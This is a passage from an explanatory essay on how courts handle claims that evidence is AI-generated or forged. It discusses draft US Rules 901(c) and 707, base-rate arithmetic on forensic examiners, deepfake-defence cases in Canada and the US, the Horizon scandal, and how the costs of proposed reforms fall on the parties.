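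The other weakness is that the evidence a challenger needs is often on the opponent's phone. A man accused of making a threat in a recording can deny under oath that he said it, but the draft does not settle whether his denial would satisfy the first step, and a denial is not among Capra's eight facts. If a denial is enough, any liar willing to risk perjury can force the other side to prove authenticity, but if more is required, an innocent man with no expert and no access to the phone may never get an inquiry.

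In May 2026 the committee decided that no amendment was warranted for now, because courts had so rarely had to deal with deepfakes. It relied partly on the Federal Judicial Center's survey of judges. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reports that the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, had raised the idea of a survey at the previous autumn's meeting. According to Brinsa, 45 per cent of the judges replied, and most of the 15 who reported a challenge had seen only one.

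One reply to the survey also describes a case that a search of court rulings on authenticity would have missed. Someone was indicted in federal court in Texas based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket. The fabrication became public only at another court hearing, on the informant's sentence for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved, and nothing public suggests that a forensic examiner caught the fake.

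OpenAI and Meta gave their October warnings at the committee's meeting in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Each company has its own system of watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output), so no single check works for all of them. Devin Norder of Meta said people could not distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both work on systems for labelling AI content, as Brinsa points out, so they had some interest in drawing attention to labels. But nothing they said supports leaving jurors to judge authenticity by ear.

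### Draft Rule 707

The committee's other draft, Rule 707, deals with evidence openly presented as AI output, such as a program's conclusion that two pictures match. It would also apply in forgery cases when a party runs a suspect recording through a deepfake detector and offers the score without an expert to explain it.

US courts already test an expert's methods for reliability under Rule 702. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to AI output offered without an expert, so parties could not avoid them by leaving the expert out. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the proposal's history. The evidence rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public commented from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

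The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included comments on the draft rule in its May meeting papers. Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman strongly supported the rule, saying that parties often call the wrong person to vouch for technical evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted courts to require an expert every time, giving the example of police officers who testify that they used a tool as trained but do not know how it works. The New York County Lawyers' Association and the American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the draft.

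The Justice Department objected mainly to cost and confusion. Doctors interpret heart monitor readings in court without being able to explain the electronics, and accident investigators do the same with car data recorders. The department feared opponents would use the rule to demand an expert on each machine. It also argued that a party who named an expert in advance would make the rule unnecessary, while one who didn't might be unable to answer a late challenge.

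Capra replied that the rule would cover only output that amounts to expert opinion, so it would not apply to a dashboard camera, which only records what happens. That answers most of the examples. The timing objection was stronger, and the revised draft requires advance notice. It also replaces the broad term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires an expert except in unusual circumstances.

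Some critics thought the original was too weak. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that includes large companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether either rule was necessary and whether companies could work with it.

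The rule would both help and hurt someone who suspects a recording is fake. It would stop a jury from hearing a bare score of "86 per cent fake" from a program whose error rate nobody knows, but it would also stop a party who can afford a detector but not an expert from using the score at trial. A judge deciding whether to admit the recording might still consider the score, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not bind judges on such preliminary questions.

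As of early December 2026, neither draft rule was in force or open for public comment. The committee has never published Rule 901(c). It published Rule 707 once, rewrote it and decided in May not to publish the new version yet. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

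Even if the committee changed its mind quickly, the ordinary process would be slow. If the committees approved Rule 901(c) for publication in the first half of 2027, the public would comment from August 2027 to February 2028. The rule would then need approval from two committees, the Judicial Conference, and finally the Supreme Court, so the earliest normal effective date would be December 2029. Judge Furman considered a one-year delay reasonable if it helped get the rule right. Having the text ready in advance would make a year's delay matter less, but most of the waiting comes after the drafting.

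### What a clean examination would be worth

Under either the present rules or the drafts, a court may have to decide how far to trust an item that examiners have cleared. The answer depends on three rates. Write p for the share of challenged items that are forged, c for the share of forgeries that examiners catch, and f for the share of genuine items that they wrongly flag as forged. Then

share of cleared items that are forged = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

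If 5 per cent of challenged items are forged, and examiners catch 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine items, then the share of cleared items that are forged is 0.05 × 0.10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.6 per cent. The table shows the results for 2,000 challenged items under these assumptions, then with AI cutting the catch rate to 50 per cent, and finally with forgery also twice as common.

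| | Starting assumptions | Catch rate falls to 50% | Catch rate 50% and 10% of items forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged items | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Forged items cleared | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Genuine items cleared | 1,805 | 1,805 | 1,710 |
| Forged items flagged | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Genuine items flagged | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Chance that a cleared item is forged | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Chance that a flagged item is genuine | 51% | 66% | 47% |

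On the starting assumptions, a clean examination deserves the confidence examiners have traditionally placed in it, because it reduces the chance of forgery about ninefold, from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. With a catch rate of 50 per cent, it only about halves the chance. In the last column, an item that has passed examination is slightly more likely to be forged than an unexamined item in the first column.

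Courts could not treat a party's lack of skill as making up for the lower catch rate, because the scenario assumes that unskilled people can now make forgeries that pass. They would have to rely more on motive, access to the file and records held by other people. Nobody has measured how far AI lowers the catch rate, so the 50 per cent is an assumption about a possible future, not an estimate of the present.

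A 5.5 per cent chance that a recording is forged is tolerable in most civil cases, where the court decides what is more likely than not. It is much harder to accept in a criminal trial that depends on one recording, because about one in 18 recordings cleared by an expert would still be forged.

About half of the flagged items are genuine even with good examiners, because genuine items so outnumber forged ones. Under draft Rule 901(c), a judge who had only the flag to go on would narrowly admit the item on the starting assumptions and narrowly exclude it on those in the last column, even though the examiners' report might be identical in both cases. The outcome would depend on how common the judge thought forgery was, and no court has a reliable figure for that. Judges therefore need the reasons behind a flag more than the flag itself, because a font newer than the document's stated date or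 a contradictory bank record can settle the matter and a score cannot.

### Genuine evidence called fake

Claims that genuine evidence is fake also change these figures. Suppose baseless claims become so common that only 1 per cent of challenged items are forged, while examiners remain as good as in the first column. Then 85 per cent of the items they flag would be genuine. Baseless claims use up examiners' time and make their findings less trustworthy, which is the best argument for requiring some evidence before a court hears a challenge.

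Two Ontario decisions from 2025 have become the reference points in Canada. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) describes one of them, *R. v. Medow*, which Justice Brock Jones heard. The charges arose from a traffic stop and included impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer and assaulting one. The officer's body camera and car camera recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that somebody had altered the footage or made a deepfake as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

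The police controlled both cameras, so the two recordings were not independent evidence against an allegation of police conspiracy. For the allegation to be true, though, someone would still have had to falsify the same encounter from two positions and make the versions agree, which is harder than falsifying one recording. The accused offered no support for the allegation, and the judge rejected it.

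The other decision is *R. v. Cheng*, which the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance cites alongside *Medow* in discussing the "deepfake defence", as Lee reports. The updated guidance, released on 20 October, is intended to help federally appointed judges with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has also drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases, and the text is due in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

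American defendants have tried the same defence. Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, two men charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, suggested that video of their clients might be fake. Courts convicted both. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made recorded statements about his cars' self-driving abilities, arguing that famous people are targets for deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called that position deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the statements.

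Judges can also respond to the vaguer tactic of suggesting that no recording can be trusted. The note to draft Rule 901(c) cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence show the jury how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

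These cases suggest that courts handle unsupported claims of fakery well, but they are less reassuring about private recordings. Police footage comes with logs, a known device and an officer to question, and hundreds of people filmed the Capitol attack. A woman who recorded her husband's threats at home may have one file on one phone. If he claims that she made it with AI, she has far less evidence to rebut him than the police had in *Medow*, and a judge who knows how easily people can clone voices may find his denial more plausible.

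Published rulings also leave out claims that evidence is forged when those claims succeed without a ruling. A prosecutor may drop a charge because a jury might doubt the only video, or a woman may settle her case because she cannot afford to prove that her recording is real. Court reports cannot show how often this happens, just as they cannot show how often forgeries succeed.

### Lawyers' duties and trust in computers

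Louisiana's Act 250, in force since 1 August 2025, requires lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it to a court. A lawyer who knew, or would have known through reasonable diligence, that evidence was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing this.

Louisiana's standard makes sense because a lawyer can easily ask a client for the phone, the original message and an explanation before anyone else has seen the exhibit. It is also stricter than the bad-faith test that spared Andrea Rossbach's lawyer, because carelessness can be enough to violate it.

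The duty has two limits. A client who can deceive a court can also deceive a lawyer, particularly with a forgery that a reasonable inspection would not catch. The duty also does not apply to people without lawyers, such as the plaintiffs who offered the *Mendones* videos.

English law illustrates a different problem, how far a court should trust a record because a computer produced it. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since Parliament repealed that requirement, criminal courts have presumed that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office used records from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for theft and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, including some brought by other prosecutors, and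 in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute.

The presumption that computers work correctly meant a sub-postmaster had to produce evidence of a fault in a system that only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could inspect. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025.

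Reform matters for forged evidence because company records are among the best checks on a forger. If every party had to prove that a bank's computers worked before using a statement, a tenant or a small trader would find that check too expensive. Keeping the presumption that computers work would repeat the Horizon problem whenever an institution's own records are in dispute. Under a compromise proposed by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, the party relying on a computer record would first disclose material such as known faults and audit reports, and would have to prove that the system was reliable only if this material raised a doubt.

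A bank with no stake in a dispute could meet the first stage with a short standard statement. An organisation that both keeps the records and brings the case should have to do more. The Moscow laboratory's database needed the same caution.

### Who bears the cost

Each possible change would burden someone with expense, lost time or the risk of having a genuine exhibit excluded. Which party bears that burden first often matters more than which test the judge applies, because the parties seldom have equal resources.

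| Change | Who pays first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required before a court hears a challenge | The person who suspects a fake | Poor litigants cannot get an inquiry |
| Heavier burden on the party offering the item | The person with the recording or document | Courts exclude genuine evidence |
| Court-appointed expert | The parties or the public, as the court and the law direct | Delay, and too few experts |
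| Order to produce the original file or device | Whoever holds it | Loss of privacy, and penalties for innocently lost phones |
| Sanctions for proven forgery | The forger, after the accuser has paid for proof | Little effect on forgeries nobody detects |

Draft Rule 901(c) combines the first two. It protects the owner of genuine evidence from an opponent who only alleges a deepfake, but not from one who can hire an expert. Suppose a violent husband pays for a report that points to unexplained compression in his wife's recording. Messaging apps routinely cause such compression, but the report might still satisfy the first step. The wife would then have to prove authenticity, and her own testimony would not ordinarily be enough. A judge could reduce that danger by considering ordinary explanations at the first step, before any burden moves to her.

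Court-appointed experts would help more with the parties' unequal resources. Federal judges can already appoint an expert under Rule 706, and in most civil cases they decide how the parties share the bill. A judge can make the richer side pay first, or the side that has refused to produce a file. Appointing an expert does not shorten the queue for examiners, so it makes sense mainly when a single item could decide the case and cheaper checks have not settled whether it is genuine.

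Ordering original files is the easiest of the five changes and needs no new rule, but judges would have to ask for more than the evidence rules demand. Under Rule 1001, a printout of electronic information counts as an "original" if it reflects the information accurately, so a printed text message may satisfy the rule without anyone producing the phone. A judge can order the digital file anyway, and limit the order to one conversation or have a neutral person copy it. Such an order burdens forgers most, because they must produce a file with a believable history or explain why there is none. It also burdens honest people who lost the file when they replaced a phone.

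Sanctions put no burden on honest parties who haven't been accused, but they come late. In *Gunter v. Alutiiq Advanced Security Solutions* (2021), a federal judge declined to recommend dismissing a suit for allegedly fabricated evidence without clear forensic proof of the fabrication. In the same year, Judge Cote dismissed Rossbach's suit, where the impossible emoji was easy to explain and check. The judge in *Gunter* was right to be cautious, because dismissal would end a claim that might be genuine. But the ruling leaves the victim of a good forgery to pay for a forensic examination before the forger risks anything serious.

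The threat of sanctions also weakens as forgeries improve. A forger who cares only about money will expect to gain from forging unless

sanction > amount at stake × chance of escaping ÷ chance of being caught

If $10,000 is at stake and courts catch nine forgers in ten, a sanction of about $1,100 is enough to deter forgery. If they catch half, the sanction has to be $10,000, and if they catch one in ten, $90,000. Few private litigants could pay $90,000, and a forger trying to win custody of a child may not care about money at all.

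People without lawyers gain least from rules that depend on notice, expert reports and formal showings. A tenant may not know that she had to raise her suspicion of forgery before the trial, and a mother in family court may first learn about a recording on the morning of the hearing. Brinsa reports that a Virginia state judge described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. The draft federal rules would not apply in state family courts, although states often copy federal rules.

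Judges in those courts can do some of the checking themselves. Before a hearing, a court could have each side fill out a one-page sworn form stating who made each recording or screenshot, on what device, and whether the original still exists. At the hearing, the judge could ask both people to open the same conversation on their own phones. Neither step needs an expert, and the other side can check the sworn answers for lies. A careful forger could still prepare answers, and a judge with 20 cases that day may not have time to ask. If a message thread is gone from both phones, the judge is left with two people's accounts of what was in it.
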